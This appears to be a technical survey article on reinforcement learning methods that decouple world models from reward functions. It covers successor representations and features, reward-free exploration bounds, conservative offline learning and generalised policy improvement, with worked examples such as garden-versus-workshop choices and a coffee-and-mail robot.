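# Decoupling world models from rewards so that individuals can specify their own objectives

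## How prediction and reward can be separated

Decoupling a world model from rewards means training an AI system to predict how its environment behaves without telling it which outcomes are good, so that each user can supply an objective later. A world model is a learned model that predicts the result of an action in a given situation. A reward function is a rule that defines an objective by scoring situations. Most trial-and-error systems learn the two together. An engineer picks one reward function. The system practises with it, perhaps for millions of steps, and becomes skilled at that one job. Someone who wants a different outcome has to train the system again.

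Decoupling aims to let people share predictions while keeping their own objectives. A robot in a kitchen should do different things for different people, even though the kitchen's layout and what happens when a glass is dropped are the same for everyone.

This idea can be stated exactly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can choose actions to collect reward. For a fixed way of behaving, prediction and reward can be separated with a few lines of algebra. But people usually want to find the best way of behaving for them rather than evaluate a fixed one, and the best one depends on the reward.

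### States, actions and value

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of states (for a delivery robot, its position and battery charge), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each state after taking a given action in the current one. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a discount factor γ and a reward function r, which is the only component that represents what anyone wants.

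The agent, the program that acts, follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9, so a delay of twenty steps reduces it to about an eighth. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

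The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The Q-function asks the same thing about an action. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …

where s₁ is the state that the action leads to, s₂ the one after it, and so on. An agent with an accurate Q-function for a good policy has an easy life: it compares the available actions and takes the one with the highest number.

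Those numbers are convenient, but each one combines a prediction of where the agent will go with a judgement of what it will find there, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. *Predictive representations*, a review of the field by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), points out that a small local change, such as a new reward in one state, can make the stored values of distant states wrong, so the agent needs a lot of new learning to correct them.

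### Counting visits instead of reward

The successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, offers a way to separate prediction from reward. Dayan proposed that two states are alike to the extent that similar states follow them, and that a system can learn to describe states this way from experience. The agent predicts accumulated visits to each state instead of accumulated reward.

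For a fixed policy, M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. A visit on the next step counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, then γ², and so on. In environments with continuous states, an agent may never reach the same state twice, so *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) develops the theory using discounted time spent in a region. This more general quantity is called the successor measure, and the table of visits to individual states is a special case.

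The link to reward takes one rearrangement. The reward at any step equals the sum, over all states s′, of r(s′) times an indicator that is 1 if the agent is in s′ at that step and 0 otherwise. Put this into the definition of Q and collect the terms state by state. Since r(s′) is the same whenever the visit happens, it comes out of the sum over time, and what remains beside it is the discounted count of visits:

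Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × r(s′), summing over every state s′

or, for short, Q = M r. The left factor holds the predictions: how the environment responds and what the policy does in it. The right factor holds the objective, and a user can replace it without touching the left. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) puts the same fact in terms of probability. Rescaled by 1 − γ, the visit counts add up to 1, so value is, up to that scale, the average reward at a randomly drawn future state.

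As Blier and colleagues note, each entry of M is the policy's value for someone who assigns a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to every other state. The entries of the full table therefore cover every possible target state, and the policy's value under any other reward function is a weighted sum of these entries.

The identity assumes that reward is assigned to states, so an objective such as "go to the garden once and then never again" can be expressed only if the state includes whether the agent has already been there.

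An algorithm can learn M without using rewards. The visit counts satisfy a recursion in which M(s, a, s′) equals the probability that the next state is s′, plus γ times the expected visits to s′ after that step. A learning algorithm can enforce this equation on recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Every recorded step helps it learn M, whereas an agent that learns only from reward may wander for a long time before it receives any. *Shift Before You Learn* (2025) calls the task of estimating M "reward-free policy evaluation".

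M differs from a world model in the everyday sense, which predicts one step at a time. To plan with a one-step model, an agent simulates many possible futures and adds up the reward along each of them, and it has to do this again for every new objective. M stores visit counts already summed over future steps, so the agent can skip the simulation. But M is less flexible. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) measured part of this loss in simulated mazes. When they blocked a corridor, an agent with a stored M still headed for the barrier, because its visit counts for the earlier parts of the route were still based on an open path. M can also be too large to store in full. A table over a million states has a trillion entries, so practical methods compress it.

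### A garden, a workshop and three users

Suppose an agent at a start state can enter either a garden or a workshop, where it then stays forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

Under the garden policy the agent is in the garden on the next step and on every step after that, so the discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The recursion gives the same answer: if x is the number of visits, then x = 1 + 0.9x, and x = 10. The agent makes no visits to the workshop. The workshop policy gives the mirror image, 10 visits to the workshop and none to the garden. (Some authors, Blier and colleagues among them, start the count with the current state. The start then takes the first unit of the total and the destination gets 9. The argument is the same either way.)

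Three people now use the agent. Each supplies two numbers, a score for the garden and a score for the workshop, and the remaining calculation is multiplication.

| Scores (garden, workshop) | Value of garden policy | Value of workshop policy |
|---|---|---|
| First user: (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Second user: (0, 1) | 0 | 10 |
| Third user: (0.3, 0.5) | 3 | 5 |

The agent learned nothing new between rows. With both sets of visit counts, it serves each person correctly, including the third, whose mixed tastes nobody anticipated.

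### Why one set of predictions is not enough

If the workshop policy is removed, the system stores only the result of following the garden policy from the start, which is 10 visits to the garden and none to the workshop. This is all the first user needs. For the second user the product is zero, which is correct because the garden policy is worth nothing to this person, but the system has no other policy to offer. The third user gets 3 when 5 was available.

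*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney et al., 2016) describes classical reinforcement learning as alternating between policy evaluation, which works out how good a policy is, and policy improvement, which uses the result to pick better actions. Once M is known for a policy, Q = M r evaluates that policy for any reward function with a single multiplication. This does not solve policy improvement, because the best policy changes with the reward, and M changes with the policy.

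The problem seems to go away if the store also includes the action that the garden policy never takes, which is to enter the workshop first and follow the garden policy from there. This entry is also 10, because the agent cannot leave the workshop. Comparing the two actions now gives the right choice for the second user. This comparison is one round of policy improvement, and it is enough here only because the agent has a single choice to make.

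This fails when the agent has an earlier choice to make. Suppose the agent begins in a hall that leads to the start and has a bench where it can sit forever. Under the stored policy, the agent walks from the hall to the start and then into the garden. A new user scores the workshop 1, the bench 0.2 and everything else 0. According to the stored predictions, walking to the start leads to the garden and is worth 0, while sitting on the bench is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2. So the agent sits down, even though walking to the start and then into the workshop would have been worth 9.

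Russek and colleagues produced the same failure in a maze. They trained an agent over many trials to reach a reward from two starting points, then placed a larger reward elsewhere and let the agent learn about it there. From one of the starting points, the agent kept heading for the smaller reward, because its visit counts came from old routes that never led to the larger one. They report that no setting of the algorithm's parameters fixes this. The agent did better on an easier test. When it had built its M by wandering at random, it found the shortest path to a newly placed reward straight away, because it had visited all parts of the maze rather than just those along a practised route.

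Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, trace the underlying problem to the way choices depend on one another. Whether to turn left now depends on which way the agent will turn at the next junction, and a new goal can change both turns, but a stored M holds the later turns fixed. Their partial solution is to penalize the agent for departing from a default policy, such as choosing at random. A single table computed under the default policy then gives the optimal values for any assignment of rewards to end states. In simulated decision trees seven choices deep, the method came close to the optimal path. However, it is exact only for the problem with the added penalty, and it requires tasks that end.

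It is still unclear how much the limit matters in practice. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) deliberately uses only the single round of improvement, starting from the M of whatever policy gathered the data. It acknowledges that this does not recover the best policy, but presents the method as competitive. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the approach has performed well, but stress that it has no guarantee, even when the data include every step the best policy would need.

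A guarantee requires more than one M. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that finding the best Q-function for a reward requires the successor measure of the policy that is best for that reward. It would be infeasible to list all possible rewards to some precision and learn a policy for each, a crude solution that *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) mentions only to set aside. Any workable method has to exploit the overlap between tasks. For example, knowing how to get from a to b and from b to c provides much of the information needed to get from a to c.

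### Where a person's objective enters

The methods differ in what the user must supply. One family describes each state by a short list of features, and the user specifies the objective by giving each feature a weight. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change; the prices are the weights. Their successor features are discounted counts of features instead of states. Forward-backward representations, which learn a compressed factorisation of M for many policies at once, accept a wider range of input. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) lets the user write down a reward function, name a target state or score some sample states.

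Goal-conditioned policies let users specify an objective only as a target state. This is easy to do but rather limiting. The third user, who likes the garden a little and the workshop somewhat more, can't express those preferences as a single target.

With an explicit one-step world model, a planner can simulate futures and score them with a separate reward or cost function that specifies the objective. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Satija and Pineau, 2018) describes an early system of this kind. Its dynamics module learns from recorded trajectories that contain no rewards, and can be used for planning. Each new objective leaves the dynamics module unchanged but requires training a separate reward module from scratch.

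For language models, the objective comes from a reward model that scores text, and users can share its components while weighting them differently. Prediction is less neutral here than in a maze, because a model trained on human writing learns human preferences along with facts. Some of those preferences may influence its behaviour even though no user asked for them (value leakage).

Touati and Ollivier make the central question testable by asking whether a system can learn one object from an environment without rewards and then use it, with no planning, to produce a nearly optimal policy for a reward function specified later. Researchers call this zero-shot when the networks need no further training for the new objective. Touati and colleagues compare such a system with an ordinary agent trained on the same data for that one reward. For a system meant to serve individuals, the evidence has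 to show how close the shared model comes to that agent on objectives its developers never saw, and whether the system's behaviour follows the user's objective or something left over from training.

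## Collecting experience without rewards

A shared world model has to learn from experience collected before users have specified their objectives. This experience contains no rewards, but they are easy to add later by running a reward function over the stored states. It is harder to decide where the agent should go while collecting the data. An engineer with one task in mind can concentrate on the states that matter for it, but someone collecting for unknown users can't rule out any state, because a future user may care about it.

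### What it costs to prepare for every objective

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much experience an agent needs to collect before it receives a reward function. The agent acts in episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions. In the exploration phase, it records what happens without receiving any reward. In the planning phase, someone supplies a reward function, and the agent must use only its records to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

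The guarantee is that, with high probability, one dataset is good enough for every reward function at once, including any that someone chooses after seeing the results for earlier ones.

For each state and each step of the episode, the exploration algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, then runs a standard learning algorithm to find policies that reach that state. The agent then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random and records an episode. The recorded frequencies with which each action led to each next state form an estimated world model, which any ordinary planner can use to optimise a new reward.

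Some states are so hard to reach that no amount of exploration would be enough to study them all. Jin and colleagues therefore ignore any state that every policy has only a tiny probability of reaching. Because they limit rewards to between 0 and 1 per step, such a state can add very little to anyone's total reward. A user who regards one very rare outcome as a million times worse than anything else can still rescale their rewards to fit this range, but the differences between all other outcomes then become tiny, and ε has to shrink with them.

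Preparing for every reward takes more data than learning one task. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) establishes the exact rate, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for environments whose transition probabilities may change from step to step. Reward-free exploration takes S²AH³/ε² episodes, S times as many as the SAH³/ε² needed for a single known reward, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and ε the allowed error.

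The extra factor arises because the agent has to learn more about each action. Suppose an action can lead to any of a hundred rooms with roughly equal chances. For one known reward, the agent only needs the action's average reward, which is a single number. But if the reward is specified later, the agent needs the chance of ending up in each room, or about a hundred numbers per action, because a future user might value any combination of rooms. Jin and colleagues build an environment with many such choice points and prove that no algorithm can avoid learning these numbers.

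In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such results, Steier (2026) puts the break-even point at roughly S different rewards, where S is the number of states. In a building with 100 locations, exploring once for everyone takes about as much experience as exploring separately for 100 tasks. If each user has a different task, shared exploration therefore takes more experience than separate exploration for ten users, but less for a thousand.

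The factor disappears if the possible objectives are limited in advance. Ridel and Cohen show that when rewards come from a fixed list of moderate size, the main part of the experience requirement falls to that of a single task. A developer who offers such a list therefore needs far less experience than one who lets people specify any objective. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that the extra experience is also unnecessary in linear environments, where known features determine the transition probabilities. However, in Steier's definition of this setting, every reward must also be a weighted sum of those features.

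### Where the records come from

These theorems mostly concern environments small enough to list every state. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so practical systems use rules of thumb to explore.

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots to compare nine methods of collecting experience without task rewards, and released the resulting datasets as a benchmark called ExORL. One method acts at random. Curiosity methods reward the agent for reaching situations that a predictive model gets wrong, which pushes it towards what it has not yet learned. Other methods reward it for spreading out over the state space, or for acquiring a set of clearly different skills. Each method normally gathered a million steps. The researchers then scored the records with a task's reward function and trained a policy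 on the fixed dataset, with no further practice.

In their main comparison, the researchers trained policies for standing, walking, running and flipping on each of two datasets. One was exploratory data. The other was an ordinary agent's replay buffer, the experience it stored while learning to make a two-legged robot stand. Policies trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher on average. The standing data worked for standing but not for the other three tasks.

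Adding a task reward to the curiosity reward during collection helped only when that task was related to the one learned later. A robot could learn to walk from data collected while it was rewarded for exploring and standing, but it learned to run backwards poorly from data collected while it was rewarded for exploring and running forwards. Mixing datasets after collection was more promising. A million-step mixture containing 25% exploratory data did nearly as well on new tasks as a million steps of purely exploratory data.

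A curiosity-driven collector ignores users' rewards but still favours some parts of the world over others. On a robot-arm task, random movement produced better data than any of the deliberate methods, because these drove the arm outside its workspace, where there was nothing useful to do.

Outside simulation, developers often have to use existing records, such as hospital files, driving logs, robot demonstrations, or motion capture of people moving. For language models, the equivalent is human writing. Jeen's doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes real-world datasets as small and homogeneous. The people and controllers that produced them were doing jobs that didn't require them to try everything.

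### Why agents overrate actions nobody tried

Coverage describes how fully a dataset includes the states and actions that a new objective may need. Theorists measure it by dividing how often each state-action pair would occur under the desired policy by how often it occurs in the data. If a user's best policy spends 40% of its steps in the workshop and the data spend 1%, the ratio is 40. The larger the worst ratio, the more data the agent needs. If the policy depends on something absent from the data, the ratio is infinite, and Steier notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. The exploration algorithm of Jin and colleagues keeps the ratio below 2SAH for every policy, at every state that can be reached often enough to matter, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode.

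Agents tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from their data, which makes poor coverage a more serious problem. A neural network returns a value for any action, including those absent from its training data, and these estimates contain errors. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the network's errors are spread evenly between −3 and +3. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 2.5 on average, and a policy that maximizes estimated value will choose that action.

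An agent that could practise would try the action, find it worthless and lower the estimate, but an agent with a fixed dataset can't. Worse, the error spreads backwards to states that the data cover well, because the learning rule for successor measures and Q-functions estimates the value of each step from the estimated value of the next.

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2024) showed this in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, using forward-backward models of the successor measure. These models represent each user's objective as a task vector, a short list of numbers. As the researchers made the training data smaller or less varied, the model predicted higher values, but its policies collected little reward.

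They also built a simple test. In a maze where the agent starts at the upper left, they deleted every recorded movement to the left. The remaining data still contained everything needed to reach two target locations. The standard model reached neither, because it overestimated the value of the deleted movements.

### Making the shared model cautious

Jeen and colleagues' remedy adapts a method from single-task learning called conservative Q-learning. They add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

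penalty = c × (average value of the actions the model currently rates highly − average value of the recorded actions)

The number c sets the strength of the penalty. (The full version has an extra term that keeps the highly rated actions varied.) Training now lowers the values of highly rated actions that the data do not support and raises the values of recorded actions. Because the objective is not known in advance, the penalty applies across randomly drawn task vectors. A second version penalises predicted visits instead of values. This amounts to assuming that an untried action is unlikely to lead anywhere. In the maze with the deleted movements, the version that penalises values reached both targets.

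For the main test, the researchers took three ExORL datasets of varying quality and kept only 100,000 steps of each. Across 17 tasks, the standard model's overall score was 99. Penalising visits raised it to 136, and penalising values raised it to 148, about 50% above the standard model. The version that penalised values also scored 20% higher than conservative Q-learning trained separately for each task with its reward available. Almost every method, including this one, did badly on the randomly collected data.

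The gain depends heavily on the data. On the full datasets, the standard model scored 256 and the cautious ones scored 267 and 271. On D4RL, a benchmark whose records come from agents pursuing a particular task, the standard model reached only 10% of the single-task score. Adding the value penalty multiplied its result by 6.8, which was still below the single-task score.

In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found that the correction was incomplete. A count of future visits can't be negative, yet both the standard model and the one that penalises visits predicted many negative counts, along with some enormous ones. Their system, BREEZE, estimates the value of the next step only from actions in the data and trains the policy to stay close to recorded behaviour. On 100,000 steps of curiosity-driven data, it scored 525 on the two-legged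 robot, against 350 for Jeen and colleagues' value penalty and 264 for the standard model. It scored higher in 11 of 12 such comparisons.

Caution doesn't explain all of that improvement, because BREEZE also uses a more expressive network and a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct good actions at once. On a four-legged robot with the full curiosity data, replacing the diffusion model with a simpler policy cut the score from 725 to 530. The same experiments also provide some evidence that caution can hurt performance when data are plentiful. On full datasets, the value penalty did worse than the standard model in 10 of 12 comparisons, although many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

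Another option is to learn the features without evaluating untried actions. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns them by predicting the next state in compressed form. Adding the usual recursion, which may evaluate actions outside the data, made the resulting policies worse on D4RL data with low coverage. Training the policy still requires a penalty for departing from recorded behaviour.

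### Drawing practice tasks from the recordings

The data can also determine which objectives the model trains on. During pretraining, the system generates task vectors and learns a policy for each. Ideally, some of these vectors will resemble a real user's objective. Most methods sample them uniformly from all directions.

In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue that this wastes most of the practice. A robot's body and the laws of physics allow only certain combinations of features to vary. A random direction in a space of many features mostly points away from those combinations, so good and bad policies earn nearly the same reward and the system has little to learn from. They prove that the average variance in reward between policies equals the total variance of achievable behaviour divided by the number of features.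 If each added feature captures less and less new behaviour, this average falls towards zero.

Their alternative cuts random segments from the recorded trajectories, adds up the discounted features along each one, and scales the sum to length 1. The result is the task vector that gives that segment the highest score. They fit a smooth distribution to 10,000 of these vectors and draw the practice tasks from it. Scores rose by 20% on average, improving in 13 of 15 tests and staying similar in the other two. With 750 or more features, uniform sampling almost completely failed on two of the three robots, while the new method kept working.

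Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours which are possible but rarely recorded may be under-represented. Mixing uniform tasks back in, a possible safeguard, generally lowered the scores. But those scores come from tasks such as walking, running and jumping, which the researchers describe as likely to resemble recorded behaviour, so the scores are weak evidence of what happens to a user who wants something unusual.

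### Whose objectives the recordings favour

If nobody in the data ever entered the workshop, a model can't learn what happens there, so it will poorly serve a user who wants the workshop, however clearly they state their objective. Penalties for departing from recorded behaviour are subtler because they affect the outcome even when the data contain everything a user needs.

BREEZE's rule makes this easy to calculate. Write μ(a|s) for the share of recorded choices in state s that were action a, and Q(s, a) for the action's value to the current user. The policy π maximises

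average of Q(s, a) under π − (1/β) × KL(π, μ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's choices differ from the recorded ones, and β sets how much the user's objective counts against habit. (Zheng and colleagues write this as a limit on the divergence, which leads to the same form of solution.) The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

μ(a|s) × exp(β × Q(s, a))

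so the recorded share multiplies whatever the user wants.

The agent again chooses between a garden and a workshop, with β = 0.3. As before, the better choice is worth 10, 10 and 5 to the three users, and the other choice is worth 0, 0 and 3. The table gives the probability that each user gets the better choice.

| Recorded choices (garden / workshop) | User who wants the garden | User who wants the workshop | User who mildly prefers the workshop |
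|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 95% | 95% | 65% |
| 90% / 10% | 99% | 69% | 17% |
| 99% / 1% | over 99.9% | 17% | 2% |
| 100% / 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first two users care equally strongly, and the model predicts the outcome of each choice exactly, so the difference in service comes entirely from what other people did.

The penalty acts like a built-in preference for recorded behaviour. In effect, it gives every user an extra reward of (1/β) × log μ(a|s) that they didn't ask for. With the 90/10 records, this is about −0.4 for the garden and −7.7 for the workshop, so a user has to value the workshop at least 7.3 more than the garden before the agent will choose it more often than not.

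Developers can weaken it. A higher β gives the user's objective more weight, and BREEZE also draws several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest value. With the 90/10 records and five candidates, the user in the last column would reach the workshop about 60% of the time, up from 17%. Neither measure helps with an action that is missing from the data. Zheng and colleagues chose their β by its benchmark scores, so it suits the benchmark's tasks and may not suit a person with rare tastes.

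Yarats and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. When they trained on data collected for a single task and tested on that same task, the strongest method was a version of their learning algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions. On exploratory data and new tasks, the unmodified algorithm did better.

There are good reasons to keep the pull toward well-recorded regions. Without it, a user with unusual wishes may still not get them, because the agent may choose an action whose value a network has overestimated, as it did in the maze with the deleted movements. In a hospital or on a road, that could hurt someone. Steier notes that a pessimistic agent avoids poorly recorded regions even where the true value might be high. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for many users.

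But a method can avoid actions with too little data without favoring the most common ones. The pessimistic methods that Steier surveys subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which becomes small once an action has enough records. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 recorded choices led to the workshop. Those are enough to learn what happens there, so an uncertainty penalty would be small. The KL penalty would be the same as if the data held only 100 choices and one led to the workshop, because it depends only on the proportions.

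One argument for the KL penalty is that the proportions also carry information. People may avoid the workshop because they know it is dangerous, even if none of the recorded visits ended badly, or they may just prefer gardens. A dataset of states and actions looks the same in both cases, so someone who knows why the recorded people behaved as they did has to decide how much of their caution should apply to a new user.

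## Successor features and the reuse of learned policies

Even with good data, two of the earlier problems remain. A table of visits to every state is too large to store, so successor features count a few chosen events instead. The predictions for one policy also can't serve people who want different things, which generalised policy improvement partly addresses by combining several stored policies.

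### Counting events instead of states

Take an office robot that delivers coffee and mail. Its developer describes each step with two numbers, called features: how many coffees the robot delivered on that step, and how many letters. In general, φ(s, a, s′) is a list of d features for the step from state s to state s′ under action a. A person states an objective as a list of d weights, w, and the reward for the step is

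r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

The feature span is the set of reward functions that some choice of w can produce. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) points out that the formula alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because a developer could make the reward itself one of the features. Once the developer has fixed the features, however, a new user can specify only rewards within their span.

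The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the discounted feature totals that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ(step 1) + γ φ(step 2) + γ² φ(step 3) + …

To get the value for a particular person, replace each reward in the definition of Q by φ · w. The weights then come out of the sum, as the state rewards did for visits:

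Q(s, a) = expected value of φ(step 1) · w + γ φ(step 2) · w + … = ψ(s, a) · w

When each state has its own feature, ψ is again the table of discounted visits. With only two features in total, the robot needs two numbers for each state and action, however many rooms the office has.

An agent can learn ψ from a recursion of the same kind as the one for visits:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ(s′, π(s′))

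where π(s′) is the action that the policy takes in s′. Each entry of ψ is an ordinary Q-function with a feature in place of the reward, so any standard method for learning Q-functions works.

If a new user scores some sample steps instead of naming weights, the system fits w by linear regression. It looks for the w that minimises the average of (r − φ · w)² over the samples. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the solution in closed form:

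w = C⁻¹ × (average of r × φ)

where C is the d-by-d table of average products of pairs of features. The developer can compute C in advance, so each new user costs one average and a small matrix multiplication. Getting reliable scores from a person is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.

### Combining stored policies

Suppose the developer has stored two policies. From the robot's starting point, the coffee policy has ψ = (8, 1) and the mail policy has ψ = (2, 6). The first user values both deliveries equally, while the second wants mail and is trying to give up coffee. The last column shows a policy the developer has not stored.

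| Weights (coffee, mail) | Coffee policy (8, 1) | Mail policy (2, 6) | Unstored policy (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user: (0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Second user: (−1, 1) | −7 | 4 | 0 |

The simplest way to use the table is to pick the better stored policy for each user and follow it all day. Barreto and colleagues proposed making the comparison again in every state. Their rule, generalised policy improvement, looks at every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value found anywhere:

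π(s) = the action a that maximises the largest of ψ₁(s, a) · w, ψ₂(s, a) · w, …, ψₙ(s, a) · w

The robot might then follow the coffee policy near the kitchen and the mail policy near the post room.

Their first theorem limits how much worse the combined policy can be than the best stored policy. If every stored value is accurate to within ε, then in every state the combined policy is worth at least as much as the best stored policy, minus 2ε/(1 − γ). The reason is easiest to see when the stored values are exact. If an agent about to follow stored policy i instead takes the action that the rule selects, its total can't fall, because taking that action and then following some stored policy earns at least as much as policy i would have. The same argument applies to each later step, until the combined policy has made every choice. When the values are inexact, the loss can be much larger than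 the errors. With γ = 0.9, values that are off by 0.1 can make the combined policy worth up to 2 less than the best stored policy.

The combined policy is strictly better when different stored policies have the highest value in different states. If one policy has the highest value in every state, the rule reduces to a single round of ordinary policy improvement.

That is why the first user may never get the 6. Suppose the (6, 6) policy uses a central corridor that passes both the kitchen and the post room. If the robot stepped into the corridor, either stored policy would send it back, so its rewards would arrive two steps later. With γ = 0.9, entering the corridor is worth 0.81 × 4.5, or about 3.6, under the coffee policy and 3.2 under the mail policy. Setting off for coffee is worth 4.5, so the robot does that. If the coffee policy keeps the higher value along the way, the robot never switches.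 The first theorem holds, since 4.5 is no worse than the value of either stored policy, but the user gets a quarter less than the 6 that was available.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The second theorem of Barreto and colleagues limits this loss. If the stored policies are optimal for the weights w₁, …, wₙ, then for a new user with weights w

best possible value − value of the combined policy ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest wⱼ + ε)

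where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list on any step.

The proof compares two people whose rewards differ by at most δ on every step, so the total value of any policy differs between them by at most δ/(1 − γ). A person who uses the other's best policy can lose up to twice that amount, because that policy may be worth less to them than to the other person, and their own best policy may be worth more. By the first theorem, the combined policy does at least as well as the borrowed one. The difference δ is at most φ_max times the distance between the two people's lists of weights.

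The theorem expresses the sensible idea that an agent should do well for someone who resembles a person it has already served, but the bound is loose. Suppose the developer trained the two policies for weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that a step can bring at most one coffee and one letter. The first user is about 0.71 from either, φ_max is about 1.41, and the bound on the loss is 20, even though no policy could earn this user more than 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, some trained w would have to lie within 0.035 of the user's weights. Covering all pairs of weights between 0 and 1 that closely takes a 20-by-20 grid of policies, though a careful developer needs fewer because doubling both weights leaves the best policy unchanged. The number of policies also grows exponentially with the number of features.

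Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, found a case where a small library of policies is enough. They assume k features that the agent can control independently, such as an object's horizontal position, vertical position and colour. They divide each feature's range into m intervals and train one policy per interval, for a total of km policies. Generalised policy improvement can then reach the goal in at least (m + 1)^k tasks, where the extra 1 counts the option of leaving a feature unspecified. With three features and five intervals, 15 policies cover at least 216 tasks. The result applies to tasks such as tidying toys into a box, but not to tasks whose steps must come in a fixed order, such as cooking a meal. Coffee and mail don't fit the assumption either, because time the robot spends on one is unavailable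 for the other.

Another solution is to store outcomes instead of policies. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, learn the distribution of feature totals that occur in a dataset, along with a policy that can bring about a chosen total. Given w, a system can search for the possible outcome with the highest value and act to produce it. If someone in the dataset had used the central corridor, the outcome (6, 6) would be among the options, and the system could produce it for the first user. The method worked well on several simulated robotics problems. It depends on the dataset's coverage even more directly than the other methods do, because it selects among outcomes within the dataset.

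### The original experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulated space of four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal region in the farthest room and could pick up 12 objects of three classes on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. The experiment ran for 250 tasks.

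The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average reward of a method that sometimes follows old policies. That method earned about twice as much as an agent that learned each task from scratch.

When the researchers switched off generalised policy improvement, the agent still started out ahead of the policy-reuse method, but both ended up at the same level. So a single set of successor features helped at first, and the later gains came from combining policies. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly reports that carrying successor features over to a new task made learning much faster, but that the features remained tied to the policy that produced them.

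In the second experiment, an agent controlled a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach 12 targets, but it practised on only four. As it learned to reach any one of the four, it also got better at reaching all the others, including the eight it never practised on. But the developers had defined its features as the distances to all 12 targets, so they had built the objectives into the system in advance.

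Neither experiment is zero-shot as the term is now used. The agent in the four rooms saw rewards throughout and kept learning during each task. It did learn new objectives quickly, and in sample tasks it had a good estimate of the reward after 200 steps.

### Turning the library into one network

A library needs a separate set of successor features for every policy. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) replaces the library with a single network, ψ(s, a, z), that takes a description of the policy as an extra input. This description, z, is a task vector containing the weights for which the policy is optimal. The dot product ψ(s, a, z) · w evaluates the policy for one person's weights z under another person's weights w.

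For a new user, the simplest choice is to set z = w and take the action with the highest ψ(s, a, w) · w. This works if the network has learned how good behaviour changes with the weights. The older approach, generalised policy improvement over the task vectors used in training, doesn't require the network to have learned this, but it is limited by the policies learned for those vectors. Borsa and colleagues allow any set of candidate vectors, including the training vectors together with w.

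In their version of the bound, including w among the candidates reduces the distance term to zero, but the error term depends on the worst-estimated candidate, and the network was never trained on w. A single candidate whose value is overestimated can determine the action, just as a single overestimated action could in the previous section.

Systems that pretrain without rewards draw z at random. In the version that Jeen and colleagues describe, training adjusts the network on each recorded step so that

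ψ(s, a, z) · z ≈ φ(s′) · z + γ ψ(s′, π_z(s′), z) · z

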